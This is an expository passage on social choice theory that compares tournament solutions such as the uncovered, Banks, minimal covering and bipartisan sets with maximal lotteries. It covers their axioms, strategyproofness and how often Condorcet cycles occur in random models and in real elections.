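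They also proved that the bipartisan set is the only rule that is as selective as a stable rule can be and is monotonic, composition-consistent and *regular*. A rule is regular if it chooses every option whenever all options have the same number of wins. The main step of their proof gives a reason to reject x in the six-option case without mentioning the game:

1. Add an option y that loses to 0, 2 and x and beats 1, 3 and 4. Each of the seven options now has three wins, so a regular rule must choose them all.
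2. Reverse all of y's results. A stable rule that is as selective as possible chooses y in only one of these two tournaments, so it must now reject y.
3. Option y now has the same results as x against the circle, and it also beats x. Suppose the rule chose x. By monotonicity, it would still choose x if x beat y instead. But that would only exchange the positions of x and y, so the rule would have had to choose y before the exchange. This contradicts step 2, so the rule rejects x as well.
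4. Since the rule rejects y, stability allows y to be removed without changing the choice. The rule must therefore reject x from the original six options.

If the equilibrium probabilities are unequal, we can use composition-consistency to replace each option with a symmetrical group of copies, with larger groups for more likely options. The proof then proceeds as above.

This argument for excluding x is better than the one from the game, but its second step relies on wanting the shortest possible list. Stability, monotonicity, composition-consistency and regularity do not exclude x by themselves, since a rule that always chooses every option has all four. A group that would rather keep an option until something covers it can therefore use the minimal covering set without being inconsistent. Brandt and colleagues concede that regularity is less compelling than the other properties. They don't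 know whether the theorem needs it, or whether it needs composition-consistency. In their computer search of tournaments with up to seven options, stability, monotonicity and maximum selectivity were enough to single out the bipartisan set.

### Scoring by margins

The game can also account for the size of the majorities. A party then scores the margin by which its option beats or loses to the other, instead of 1 or −1. In 1965, Germain Kreweras considered the version that uses only wins and losses, and in 1984 Peter Fishburn studied a general family that includes both versions. In the rest of this section, "maximal lottery" means the version with margins.

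If we draw one outcome from the maximal lottery and another from any rival lottery, then on average at least as many voters prefer the first outcome as prefer the second. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it for certain.

Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton (1997), in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games*, proved that the equilibrium is unique whenever the scores for different options are all odd numbers. Margins are odd if the number of voters is odd and no voter ranks two options equally. The earlier proof works here too, because the only property of 1 and −1 it uses is that they are odd.

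In the running example every margin is 1, so both versions give the same lottery. In other cases they can disagree completely. *Choosing from a weighted tournament* (De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon, 2000) gives an example with six options. Options a, b and c form one cycle, with margins of 1, and f, g and h form another, with margins of 5. Each of a, b and c beats two of f, g and h by 1 and loses to the third by 9, and each loses to a different option.

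When only wins count, each of f, g and h beats one of a, b and c and loses to the other two, so the bipartisan set is a, b and c. When margins count, the result changes because each of a, b and c beats two of f, g and h by only 1 and loses to the third by 9. Its expected score against an equal lottery over f, g and h is (1 + 1 − 9)/3 = −7/3, and the maximal lottery therefore uses only f, g and h.

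Ignoring margins can produce a lottery that every voter wants to change. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, constructed such a case with five voters and nine options, a to i. The tournament is so symmetrical that any rule that uses only wins and losses and treats the options alike must give each option a probability of 1/9. In all five rankings, each of g, h and i comes directly below one of d, e and f. Moving all the probability of g, h and i to d, e and f would therefore give every voter a better lottery. For any given option, a voter's chance of getting a result at least as good would not fall, and for some options it would rise. They also proved that lotteries based on margins never have this defect.

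This objection applies to any method that draws its final choice from a tournament alone without favoring particular options. It doesn't show that any of the nine options is a bad choice, since none of them has a rival that every voter prefers.

### More support can lower an option's chances

Maximal lotteries have a serious defect of their own, which appears even with three options. Suppose 15 voters have the following rankings:

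- 6 voters rank them abc
- 3 voters rank them bca
- 5 voters rank them cab
- 1 voter ranks them bac

Option a beats b by 7, b beats c by 5, and c beats a by 1. For a to break even against the lottery, 7 times the probability of b must equal the probability of c. For b to break even, 7 times the probability of a must equal 5 times the probability of c. The probabilities of a, b and c are therefore in the ratio 5:1:7. In any three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

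Now suppose the last voter moves c up, changing from bac to bca. The only margin that changes is c's lead over a, which rises from 1 to 3.

| Last voter's ranking | c's margin over a | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bac | 1 | 5/13 | 1/13 | 7/13 |
| bca | 3 | 5/15 | 3/15 | 7/15 |

Option c has gained support and lost none, yet its probability has fallen from about 54 percent to about 47 percent. In the game, c's larger win over a makes c more attractive to name, so the lottery has to give more probability to b, which beats c.

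The voter who switched also benefits. If that voter's true ranking is bac, falsely ranking c second instead of last raises the chance of b, the voter's favorite, from 1/13 to 1/5 and lowers the chance of c, the voter's least favorite.

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker proved that if every option loses to some other option and every possible ranking has at least one supporter, some voter can always gain by misreporting. But if there is a Condorcet winner, no voter can misreport to obtain a lottery that is more likely to give them a better result than a worse one. Voters can therefore gain by misreporting only when the method randomizes.

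Gaining support can lower an option's probability but not to zero, because the earlier test for membership in the bipartisan set also works with margins. Brandt notes in the 2022 overview that the probabilities also satisfy a weaker guarantee, which is that when x gains on y, the ratio of x's probability to y's does not fall. Here the ratio of c's probability to a's remains 7 to 5, while both lose probability to b.

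The probabilities are therefore a poor measure of how good the options are. In the first profile, c is the most likely outcome even though it beats a by only one vote and loses to b by five. A rule that drops the weakest majority would ignore c's win over a and choose a. Brandt and colleagues also report in their handbook chapter that shortening the list to the most likely option violates monotonicity, even when the lottery uses only wins and losses.

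### The axioms that single out maximal lotteries

The main argument for accepting this defect is a theorem in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015). The theorem shows that maximal lotteries are the only method that satisfies two consistency conditions and some technical assumptions.

The first condition, *population-consistency*, requires that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group can choose it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because each margin in the combined group is the sum of the two groups' margins. If no option has a positive expected score against a lottery in either group, none has one in the combined group.

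The bipartisan set violates the corresponding condition for sets, as an example with two groups of five voters shows. In the first group, two voters rank the options abc, two cab and one bca. In the second, two rank them acb, two bac and one cba. Each group has a three-way cycle, so the bipartisan set contains a, b and c in both. But among all ten voters, a beats both b and c by 2, so the bipartisan set contains only a. The two groups' maximal lotteries, which take the margins into account, are different. The first group's lottery gives c a probability of 3/5, while the second's gives 3/5 to b.

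The second condition is a version of composition-consistency for lotteries. It applies to groups of near-copies, which are options that are next to each other in every voter's ranking. Adding near-copies of an option must not change the probabilities of the options outside its group, and the group must divide its own probability as the rule would if its members were the only options. For example, if a group has probability 1/2 and the rule would choose between its two members with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, they must receive 1/3 and 1/6.

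Brandl and colleagues also proved that a rule that returns sets of options, unlike one that returns lotteries, cannot satisfy both conditions and be decisive. They call a rule decisive if, whenever it returns several options, an arbitrarily small change in the voters' preferences can leave only one. Without this requirement, a rule that rejects only unanimously inferior options satisfies both conditions.

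The original theorem described an electorate only by the fraction of voters with each ranking. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended it to finite groups of voters and examined its assumptions. Two of these are that copying the whole electorate leaves the result unchanged, and that when several lotteries are tied, adding some single voter can leave only one. The theorem also requires an unlimited supply of options. Brandl and Brandt showed that with a fixed finite supply, other methods can satisfy both conditions too.

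By the theorem, only one method satisfies both conditions and the technical assumptions. In the 15-voter example, that method lowers an option's probability after the option gains support. Any method that never does this must give up at least one of the conditions or assumptions.

*Random dictatorship*, the best-known method of this kind, picks a voter at random and chooses that voter's favorite. In the example it gives a, b and c probabilities of 6/15, 4/15 and 5/15, both before and after the switch. Moving an option up in someone's ranking can never make it less likely, and no voter can gain by misreporting. Random dictatorship is also population-consistent, but it violates composition-consistency because it divides a group's probability according to first places. More seriously, it never chooses an option that nobody ranks first, even a Condorcet winner.

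The case for maximal lotteries is strong but not decisive. Composition-consistency protects against near-copies of an option, which people can easily add. Population-consistency matters less in practice because it applies only when two groups arrive at exactly the same lottery, but the monotonicity failure can appear when a single voter changes one ranking. This failure is a real drawback for a group that draws its decision from the lottery, and voters who learn of it may reasonably distrust the method. A group that wants only a shortlist can avoid the problem because it does not need the probabilities.

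### When to draw from the lottery

Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would object to choosing a president by lottery. They consider lotteries more suitable for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch or which song a radio station plays next. Over many draws, each option comes up roughly in proportion to its probability, so an unlucky result matters less. A group can also avoid chance altogether by dividing time or money among the options in proportion to their probabilities.

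A maximal lottery can also arise without anyone calculating it. Brandt describes a process in which members of a large population meet in random pairs, and the member with the losing option adopts the winning one. The options' chances of winning can differ from pair to pair, and occasionally a member switches to a random option. After enough rounds, the shares of members holding each option are very likely to be close to a maximal lottery. In a simulation with 3,000 members, who all started with the same option, the average shares over time approached that lottery.

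Brandt also lists several fields that have rediscovered the idea. Machine-learning researchers call the maximal lottery a "von Neumann winner", and Nash learning from human feedback, a method for training language models, is designed to find an equilibrium of the same kind. Researchers working on game-playing programs use the lottery to pick a sparring partner at random from a population of bots, so that no bot wins more often than it loses, on average, against partners drawn this way.

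## How the sets relate and which properties each has

Three of the four smaller sets fit inside one another, and all four lie inside the top cycle. Writing ⊆ for "lies inside or equals", the relations are:

- bipartisan set ⊆ minimal covering set ⊆ uncovered set ⊆ top cycle
- Banks set ⊆ uncovered set ⊆ top cycle

The only inclusion left to explain is that the minimal covering set lies inside the uncovered set. Each covered option is covered by an uncovered one, which still covers it after we remove the other covered options. The uncovered set is therefore a covering set, so it contains the minimal covering set, as every covering set does.

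Seedig (2015), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, compared the rules on every tournament with up to ten options, about ten million in all. The smallest tournament in which the top cycle and the uncovered set differ has four options. The smallest has five options for the uncovered set and the minimal covering set, six for the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set, and seven for the uncovered set and the Banks set. The examples in the earlier sections have these sizes, so they are the smallest possible.

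### The Banks set and the minimal covering set

The minimal covering set and the Banks set always have an option in common. Let X be the minimal covering set, and let x be an option that the Banks rule chooses from X alone. Then x tops some chain in X, and no member of X beats every option in that chain. Suppose an option y outside X beats the whole chain. Some member z of X covers y, so z beats everything in X that y beats, including the whole chain, which contradicts the choice of x. No option therefore beats the whole chain, so x is also in the Banks set of the full menu.

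Neither the Banks set nor the minimal covering set always contains the other. In the running example, the Banks set includes c and the minimal covering set does not. For an example in which the minimal covering set includes an option that the Banks set does not, Seedig adds an option h to the seven-option tournament in which d is uncovered but cannot win under any order of voting. Option h beats a, b, c and d and loses to e, f and g.

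Since d does not beat h, the chains below d are the same as before, and d is still outside the Banks set. But the minimal covering set now contains all eight options, including d. Each of the seven options besides d beats exactly three of the other six, so a lottery that gives each of the seven probability 1/7 breaks even against all of them. Option d beats three of them and loses to four, so the bipartisan set consists of the seven without d. Every covering set must contain those seven. It must also contain d, because d reaches each of the seven in at most two steps, so none of them covers it.

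With ten options, each set can include an option that the other rejects. In Seedig's example, both sets have eight members and share seven.

### Two rules with no option in common

Neither the Banks set nor the bipartisan set always contains the other. Seedig found a tournament with eight options in which each set leaves out one option that the other includes. In 1995, Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton asked whether the two sets always share at least one option. Brandt and Grundbacher showed in 2023 that they don't, using the tournament of 36 options mentioned earlier. Its bipartisan set consists of the nine options with the most wins, and the Banks set excludes all nine.

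They first worked out what such a tournament would need. If the two sets can be disjoint at all, there is a case in which they make up the whole menu between them and the maximal lottery gives equal probability to every option in the bipartisan set. To keep those options out of the Banks set, some outsider must beat each chain they form. The construction achieves this as follows:

1. Nine core options form three groups of three. The groups beat one another in a cycle, and so do the options within each group. Every core option beats four others and loses to four, so an equal lottery over the nine breaks even against each of them.
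2. A chain of core options cannot include a whole group or draw on all three groups. The longest chains therefore have four members, two from one group and two from the group it beats. There are 27 of them.
3. For each of these chains there is one outsider that beats its four members and loses to the other five core options. Its expected score against the equal lottery is (4 − 5)/9 = −1/9, so the bipartisan set is exactly the nine core options, at probability 1/9 each.
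4. A chain with a core option on top can also contain outsiders, so the results among the 27 outsiders matter too. This was the difficult part. In the final arrangement, each core option beats 19 options, and three outsiders are enough to deal with every chain among those 19. At least one of the three always beats both the core option and the entire chain below it.

Therefore, no core option is in the Banks set. The Banks set always has at least one member, so it must contain an outsider. Any outsider could trade places with any other without changing the pattern of results, so the set contains all 27 outsiders, which have 17 wins each.

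Both rules exclude covered options, and both are monotonic and composition-consistent, but here they disagree about every option. A group that finds both rules convincing therefore cannot choose an option that both select. The minimal covering set does not narrow the choice, because it contains the nine core options and at least one member of the Banks set, and so by symmetry it contains all 36.

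The two sets differ because the Banks set contains the options that foresighted voters could reach by amendment votes, while the bipartisan set contains the options in a mixture that never loses on average. For a group not committed to the amendment procedure, the nine look like the better choice here, because they have more wins and a core option drawn at random beats any given outsider five times in nine. The case is very contrived, since it depends on how 630 pairwise results are arranged. With ten options or fewer, the two sets always overlap.

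The Banks set can also leave out the options that win most often. If a group of three similar options replaces each of e, f and g in the seven-option tournament, d has nine wins, while a, b and c have eight each. Because the Banks rule is composition-consistent, it still chooses a, b and c, but the Copeland set contains only d. This tournament has 13 options. Hervé Moulin published an example of this size in 1986, and Olivier Hudry proved in 1999 that there is no smaller one.

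A similar conflict arises with the *Slater set*, which contains the top option of each ranking that contradicts as few pairwise results as possible. In the running example, the ranking abcde contradicts only d's win over a and e's win over b, and the Slater set contains only a. The first tournament found in which the Banks set and the Slater set have no option in common had 75 options, and later researchers found examples with 16 and then 14.

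| Rules | Smallest known case with no shared option | Can a smaller case exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal covering set and Copeland set | 8 options | No |
| Banks set and Copeland set | 13 options | No |
| Banks set and Slater set | 14 options | Not below 11 |
| Banks set and bipartisan set | 36 options | Not below 11 |

Brandt and Grundbacher listed two questions in 2023 that still appear to be open: whether the tournament equilibrium set always lies inside the minimal extending set, and whether the minimal extending set always lies inside the minimal covering set. Both the tournament equilibrium set and the minimal extending set lie inside the Banks set, so the 36-option tournament shows that they too can be disjoint from the bipartisan set.

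### Which rule has which property

In the table, a rule respects unanimity if it never returns an option that every voter ranks below the same other option. "Linear" means the running time grows in proportion to the number of pairwise results.

| Rule | Monotonic | Stable | Composition-consistent | Respects unanimity | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | yes | yes | no | no | linear |
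| Uncovered set | yes | no | yes | yes | polynomial |
| Banks set | yes | no | yes | yes | one member linear; testing a given option NP-complete |
| Minimal covering set | yes | yes | yes | yes | polynomial |
| Bipartisan set | yes | yes | yes | yes | polynomial |
| Copeland set | yes | no | no | yes | linear |

The unanimity column follows from the inclusions. Brandt and Geist proved that a tournament solution respects unanimity exactly when it always chooses from the uncovered set. Among these six rules, only the top cycle can choose alternatives outside that set, so it is the only one that fails unanimity.

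Under all the stable rules, an option outside the chosen set is tested only against that set, so its wins over other rejected options make no difference. Such wins do matter for the uncovered set, the Banks set and the Copeland set, so deleting a rejected option can change which options are chosen.

The Copeland set is neither stable nor composition-consistent. In the four-option example from the discussion of the top cycle, a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. The Copeland rule chooses a and b, which have two wins each. If we delete the rejected options c and d, it chooses only a, so it is not stable. It also rejects d, which has only one win, although any composition-consistent rule would have to choose d.

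The top cycle fails composition-consistency because it can choose the wrong members of a group of similar options, but Brandt and colleagues note that it has a weaker version of the property. If the results change only within such a group, the choice outside the group stays the same, and so does whether any member of the group is chosen. The Copeland set lacks even this weaker property.

Computing a set takes a lot of computation when its definition requires a search through combinations of options. Counting wins, following short paths and solving linear equations and inequalities are manageable, but the number of chains can grow exponentially. The Slater set is even harder to compute. According to Dickey and Terzoglou, testing whether it contains a given option is complete for a class of problems that includes all of NP and is probably larger.

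The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set have every property in the table, but the choice of columns favors them. If the table included Amartya Sen's condition γ, which Moulin used to characterize the uncovered set, only the top cycle and the uncovered set would satisfy it. Someone who cares more about γ than about stability has a good reason to prefer the uncovered set.

### When voters can gain by misreporting

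Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting under any rule that always returns one winner, unless the rule is a dictatorship or some options can never win. This assumes at least three options. The theorem does not apply directly to rules that return sets, because it is not obvious when a voter prefers one set to another. There are two common answers:

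- Under *Kelly's comparison*, a voter prefers X to a different set Y if they like every option in X at least as much as every option in Y. This suits voters who know nothing about how the group will make its final pick.
- Under *Fishburn's comparison*, a voter prefers X to a different set Y if they like everything found only in X better than everything in Y, and everything in X better than everything found only in Y. This suits voters who expect a chair to pick from the set by a fixed ranking that they do not know.

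A voter who ranks a first, b second and c third prefers {a} to {b, c} under both Kelly's and Fishburn's comparisons, but prefers {a, b} to {a, b, c} only under Fishburn's. A chair with a fixed ranking would pick the same option from both {a, b} and {a, b, c}, unless the pick from the larger set was c. Without a fixed ranking, the chair might pick a from the larger set and b from the smaller, so Kelly's comparison does not rank the two sets. Neither comparison ranks {b} against {a, c}.

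A rule is *strategyproof* for one of these comparisons if no voter can obtain a set they prefer by misreporting. The Copeland set fails even for Kelly's comparison, which is the easier test. In the running example it chooses a, the last choice of voter 3, whose ranking is cebda. If voter 3 reports dceba instead, d beats every other alternative and becomes the only choice, which voter 3 prefers. The same misreport changes the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set from {a, b, d} to {d}. Voter 3 prefers b to d, so the change is not a gain under either comparison.

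### Why monotonicity and stability are enough for Kelly's comparison

Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, proved that every monotonic and stable tournament solution is strategyproof for Kelly's comparison. The first step is to show that the choice does not change when a rejected option y does worse. Suppose y loses a contest it used to win and nothing else changes. The rule still rejects y, because if it now chose y, monotonicity would require it to keep choosing y once the win was restored, and it rejected y before. Deleting y leaves the same tournament before and after the change, and by stability the deletion does not affect either choice, so the two choices are the same.

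An example shows how the rest of the proof works. Suppose a voter's true ranking is abcde. Reporting it leads to the set {c, d}, while reporting becad leads to {b, c}, which is a gain on Kelly's comparison. We build a third ranking from these two. The worst option in {b, c} is c, so we put c and everything the voter truly prefers to it on top, in the order of the false report, which gives bca. Below them we put d and e in their true order, so the full ranking is bcade.

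Changing the true ranking to bcade lowers only a, which is not in {c, d}, so the rule must still choose {c, d}. Changing the false report to bcade lowers only e, which is not in {b, c}, so the rule must still choose {b, c}. The rule cannot choose both sets from the same votes, so the supposed gain is impossible. The same argument rules out any such gain, and Brandt extends it to groups of voters who misreport together.

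The theorem covers the top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set. The uncovered set is not stable, but it is strategyproof for Kelly's comparison because it contains the minimal covering set. If every option in X is at least as good as every option in Y, the same is true of their subsets. A voter who gained by misreporting under the uncovered set would therefore also gain under the minimal covering set, unless the minimal covering set was the same single option before and after. But the minimal covering set is a single option only when there is a Condorcet winner, and then the uncovered set is that option too, so the voter would gain nothing.

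Whether the Banks set is strategyproof for Kelly's comparison was an open question in 2023 and apparently still is. The Banks set is not stable, and it does not always contain the minimal covering set or the bipartisan set, so neither argument for strategyproofness applies. It does contain the tournament equilibrium set and the minimal extending set, but voters can manipulate both.

Strategyproofness under Kelly's comparison is a modest guarantee. Brandt notes that a rule has it automatically if it always returns more than half of the options plus one, because any two such sets overlap too much for a voter to compare them. The guarantee also depends on voters not knowing how the final option will be picked. If the group announces that it will pick from the bipartisan set at random, with equal chances, voter 3 can compare {d} with an even lottery over a, b and d. A voter who strongly dislikes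 a and barely distinguishes b from d would do better by misreporting.

It also depends on voters having strict rankings. If voters may be indifferent between options, Brandt shows that no rule that always selects a Condorcet winner alone is strategyproof for Kelly's comparison when there are three or more options. In his symmetrical example, whichever option b the rule chooses, two voters rank b last and are indifferent among the rest. If both raise another option, a, to the top, a becomes the Condorcet winner and the only choice. Suppose they do so one at a time. If the first change removes b from the chosen set, the first voter gains. Otherwise the second change removes it, and the second voter gains. *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (2021) considers other kinds of rules and shows that any strategyproof rule that lets every option win alone for some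 votes must sometimes return an option that loses to all the others.

### What Fishburn's comparison rules out

More changes count as gains under Fishburn's comparison, so it is harder for a rule to be strategyproof. In the running example, voter 2 ranks the options daebc, and the uncovered set is a, b, c and d. If voter 2 instead reports dabec, swapping e and b, then b beats e. Option b now beats c and everything c beats, so it covers c. The uncovered set shrinks to a, b and d, losing only voter 2's least favorite option. The same swap removes c from the Banks set.

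Brandt and Geist proved that this weakness is unavoidable. With five or more options, no tournament solution that respects unanimity is strategyproof for Fishburn's comparison, although the uncovered set satisfies both conditions with up to four. There are about 10<sup>18</sup> possible tournament solutions on five options, too many to check one by one, so Brandt and Geist wrote the requirements as a logic problem. A computer showed within seconds that the requirements cannot all be met. From this they extracted a proof that people can follow, which needs only seven voters. The result extends to more than five options because a suitable rule for six, for example, would also give one for five if we add a sixth option that loses to all the others.

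The theorem does not apply to the top cycle because the top cycle does not respect unanimity. Suppose a false report shrank the top cycle from Y to X and the voter gained. The voter must truly rank everything in X above everything removed, so the false report cannot have strengthened X against the removed options. Since X beats them all after the false report, it also beats them under the true votes. The true top cycle could then be no larger than X, which contradicts the assumption that it was Y. A similar argument rules out gains from false reports that bring new options into the set.

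Brandt and Lederer considered all rules that depend only on the majority margins, choose the same set when the whole electorate is copied, and can choose any set of options given suitable votes. They showed that the top cycle is the only such rule that is strategyproof for Fishburn's comparison. The top cycle ignores the size of each majority, although rules in this class may use it.

A rule that uses the voters' full rankings can still have both properties. Brandt and Lederer report that the top cycle remains strategyproof for Fishburn's comparison if the group first deletes all unanimously inferior options. Deleting them only after finding the top cycle makes manipulation possible. The rule that deletes them first produces a long shortlist, which in the running example still includes all five options.

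## How far each set narrows the choice in practice

How many options each of the five sets excludes depends mostly on where the pairwise results come from. If chance alone decides the results and there are many options, four of the five sets usually exclude none of them. In real elections, all five usually contain a single winner.

### When every result is a coin toss

Suppose a fair coin decides each pair of options independently. Seedig reports that Mark Fey proved in 2008 that the Banks set of such a tournament almost always contains every option if there are enough options. The uncovered set and the top cycle both contain the Banks set, so the same is true of them. In 2012 Alex Scott and Fey extended the result to the minimal covering set.

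The uncovered set is the easiest case to explain. An option x covers y if x beats y and no third option both loses to y and beats x. The first condition holds with probability 1/2, and each third option satisfies the second with probability 3/4, so with n options, x covers y with probability ½ × (3/4)<sup>n−2</sup>. There are n(n − 1) ways to choose x and y, but this number grows much more slowly than (3/4)<sup>n−2</sup> shrinks.

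| Options | Average number of pairs in which one option covers the other |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.001 |

With 30 options, the chance that the uncovered set leaves anything out is therefore at most 14 percent.

A similar count works for the Banks set. Among 1,000 options, an option x beats about 500 others, and those 500 contain billions of chains with 14 members. For any one chain, the chance that some option beats both x and the whole chain is about 3 percent. Option x is in the Banks set if there is at least one chain for which no option does this.

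The minimal covering set contains the bipartisan set, which includes about half of the options. An option y is left out of the minimal covering set only if it loses to some member x and to every member that beats x. About half of the bipartisan set beats x, so with 100 options, y would have to lose to about 25 particular ones.

The bipartisan set is more selective. Seedig credits Fisher and Reeves (1995) with finding the exact distribution of its size, which follows from the fact that every set with an odd number of members is equally likely to be the bipartisan set. The proof goes by induction. Suppose the claim holds for all shorter menus, and take an odd set X with k members that is not the whole menu. X is the bipartisan set if two conditions hold:

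- X is its own bipartisan set when the other options are absent. By assumption this has probability 1/2<sup>k−1</sup>.
- None of the n − k outsiders has a positive score against the lottery on X. Reversing all of an outsider's results changes the sign of its score, so each outsider meets this condition with probability 1/2.

Multiplying these gives 1/2<sup>n−1</sup>, whatever the size of X. There are 2<sup>n−1</sup> sets of odd size. If n is odd, the whole menu is one of them, and it gets the remaining probability, which is also 1/2<sup>n−1</sup>.

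With 100 alternatives, the bipartisan set therefore has between 40 and 60 members about 95 percent of the time, which still leaves many to choose from.

One way to shorten such lists is to compare how secure each option's place is. Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2020), in *Margin of Victory in Tournaments*, define a chosen option's margin of victory as the smallest number of pairwise results whose reversal would remove it from the set. In the running example, the top cycle contains all five options. Reversing d's win over a would make option a the Condorcet winner and remove the other four, so each of those has a margin of 1. Removing option a takes two reversals, such as making d beat b and c, so option a is the most secure.

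A drawback of this refinement is that, with the top cycle, it favors options that have many wins only because someone has added near-copies of an option they beat. An option with more wins never has a smaller margin than one with fewer, so the options with the most wins always have the largest margin.

### Random rankings from a few voters

Coin tosses are a poor model of voting because a voter who ranks the options does not decide each pair separately. A voter who places x near the top supports it against almost every rival at once. A better random model is *impartial culture*, in which each voter independently draws a ranking and all rankings are equally likely.

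Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set under Impartial Culture*, studied this model with a fixed, odd number of voters and a growing number of options. They had in mind cases such as a small panel judging a large pool of responses from a language model. They proved that the probability that the top cycle contains every option tends to 1. With 2ℓ − 1 voters and n options, the probability that it leaves out at least one option shrinks in proportion to n<sup>−(ℓ−1)/ℓ</sup>. For three voters, ℓ is 2 and the rate is 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of options halves this probability.

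The top cycle excludes options mainly in two cases. Either a Condorcet winner is its only member, or one option loses to all the others and the top cycle contains everything else. Reversing all the rankings turns one case into the other, so the two are equally likely. Other sizes short of the full set are much rarer. With three voters, for example, the probability that the top cycle has exactly three members shrinks in proportion to n<sup>−3/2</sup>, where n is the number of options.

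In 2022 the mathematician Lisa Sauermann had already found the rate for a Condorcet winner. A rough calculation for three voters shows where the square root comes from. Suppose x is among the top 1/√n of the options in all three rankings. A rival beats x only if at least two voters rank it higher, which happens with probability at most about 3/n, so x has a reasonable chance of beating all its rivals. Any given option is this high in all three rankings with probability 1/n<sup>3/2</sup>. Since there are n options, the chance that one of them is this high is about 1/√n.

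A full calculation gives a probability of about 2.8/√n that a Condorcet winner exists among n options, for large n. With 10,000 options, there is a Condorcet winner just under 3 percent of the time, and there is an option that loses to all others just as often. In nearly all of the remaining 94 percent of cases, the top cycle contains all 10,000 options.

This does not carry over to the other four sets, because with only three voters, most options on a long menu are ranked below some other option by all three. To count the exceptions, we go down the first voter's ranking. Only the options above the k-th one can be unanimously preferred to it. Among the first k options, an average of H<sub>k</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k have no other option above them in both of the remaining rankings. Each of the k options is equally likely to be one of these, so the k-th is an exception with probability H<sub>k</sub>/k.

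Adding these probabilities gives the average number of options that no other option beats unanimously, which is about 14 out of 100, 29 out of 1,000 and 49 out of 10,000. The uncovered set and the three sets inside it contain only such options. With three voters and 10,000 options, the top cycle usually contains every option, while the other four sets each average at most about 49 members.

Unanimity is rare in larger electorates, but the smaller sets remain selective there too. Seedig simulated 51 voters with menus of up to 30 options, using several models of how voters form rankings. With ten or more options, every set except the top cycle excluded at least three quarters of the menu on average, even under impartial culture. The top cycle narrowed the choice barely more than a rule that chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and the whole menu otherwise.

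Among the other four, the bipartisan set was the most selective, followed by the minimal covering set. The uncovered set and the Banks set were less selective than both. The inclusions alone do not imply that the minimal covering set is usually smaller than the Banks set. The differences were small, and Seedig concludes that a group should choose between these rules by their properties rather than their selectivity. Shortlist sizes also varied a lot around the averages, because many of the simulated electorates had a Condorcet winner and so a shortlist of one.

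### A cycle somewhere on the menu

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked how often a cycle occurs anywhere among the options, even below a Condorcet winner. This matters for language models because a common training method gives each response a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. Each response would need a higher score than the next one in the cycle, and therefore a higher score than itself.

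Under impartial culture with at least three voters, the probability of no cycle provably shrinks at least exponentially as the number of options grows, because more options create more chances for a cycle. Three voters who rank three options at random produce a cycle one time in 18. If we divide 300 options into 100 groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.3 percent.

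Liu and colleagues extended the result to a model in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a weight, and each person ranks the responses by drawing them one at a time from those remaining, with probability proportional to weight. The chance of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero.

The result about Condorcet winners can fail unless the weights stay between two fixed limits however long the menu becomes. This condition means that a long menu must contain many responses of similar appeal. If each response instead has half the weight of the one before it, then with three voters the first response beats all the others at least 58 percent of the time, even on an endless menu.

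In the model, everyone also draws independently from the same distribution, which leaves out lasting differences between groups, such as political camps. The model also assumes that each person has a strict ranking of every response, which is hard to imagine when there are thousands of responses.

### Cycles in real elections and surveys

Real elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for one in nearly 2,000 ranked elections and more than 20,000 internet polls.

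| Contests | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked elections | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26 percent) |

The internet polls come from a free polling website where anyone can set up a vote, and many are small. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* gives figures from Andrew Myers, who runs the polling website. A Condorcet winner existed in 83 percent of nonpolitical polls with at least ten votes and in 98.8 percent of those with at least 300. Some of the small polls without a winner probably had ties at the top instead of cycles.

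One of the two American exceptions was the 2022 school director election in Oakland, California, where the three candidates formed a cycle. McCune (2023) describes the election in detail in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*.

| Winner of the pair | Loser | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson | Resnick | 12,421 to 12,165 | 256 |
| Resnick | Manigo | 12,352 to 11,753 | 599 |
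| Manigo | Hutchinson | 11,370 to 11,322 | 48 |

The totals differ because many voters ranked only one or two candidates. All five sets contain all three candidates, so none of them narrows the choice. The official method eliminated Manigo, who had the fewest first-place votes, and elected Hutchinson, although a software error had first given the seat to Resnick. Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner if just 25 of the voters who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had ranked those two the other way round.

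The other exception was a 2021 Minneapolis city council election, where three of the five candidates formed a cycle and each of them beat the remaining two. All five sets return those three candidates. McCune cautions that voters could rank only three candidates, so full rankings might have removed the cycle.

Tournaments with more options do not seem to produce much larger choice sets. Seedig examined 354 tournaments from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and only nine lacked a Condorcet winner. In those nine, the uncovered set never had more than four members, although the largest tournament had 242 options.

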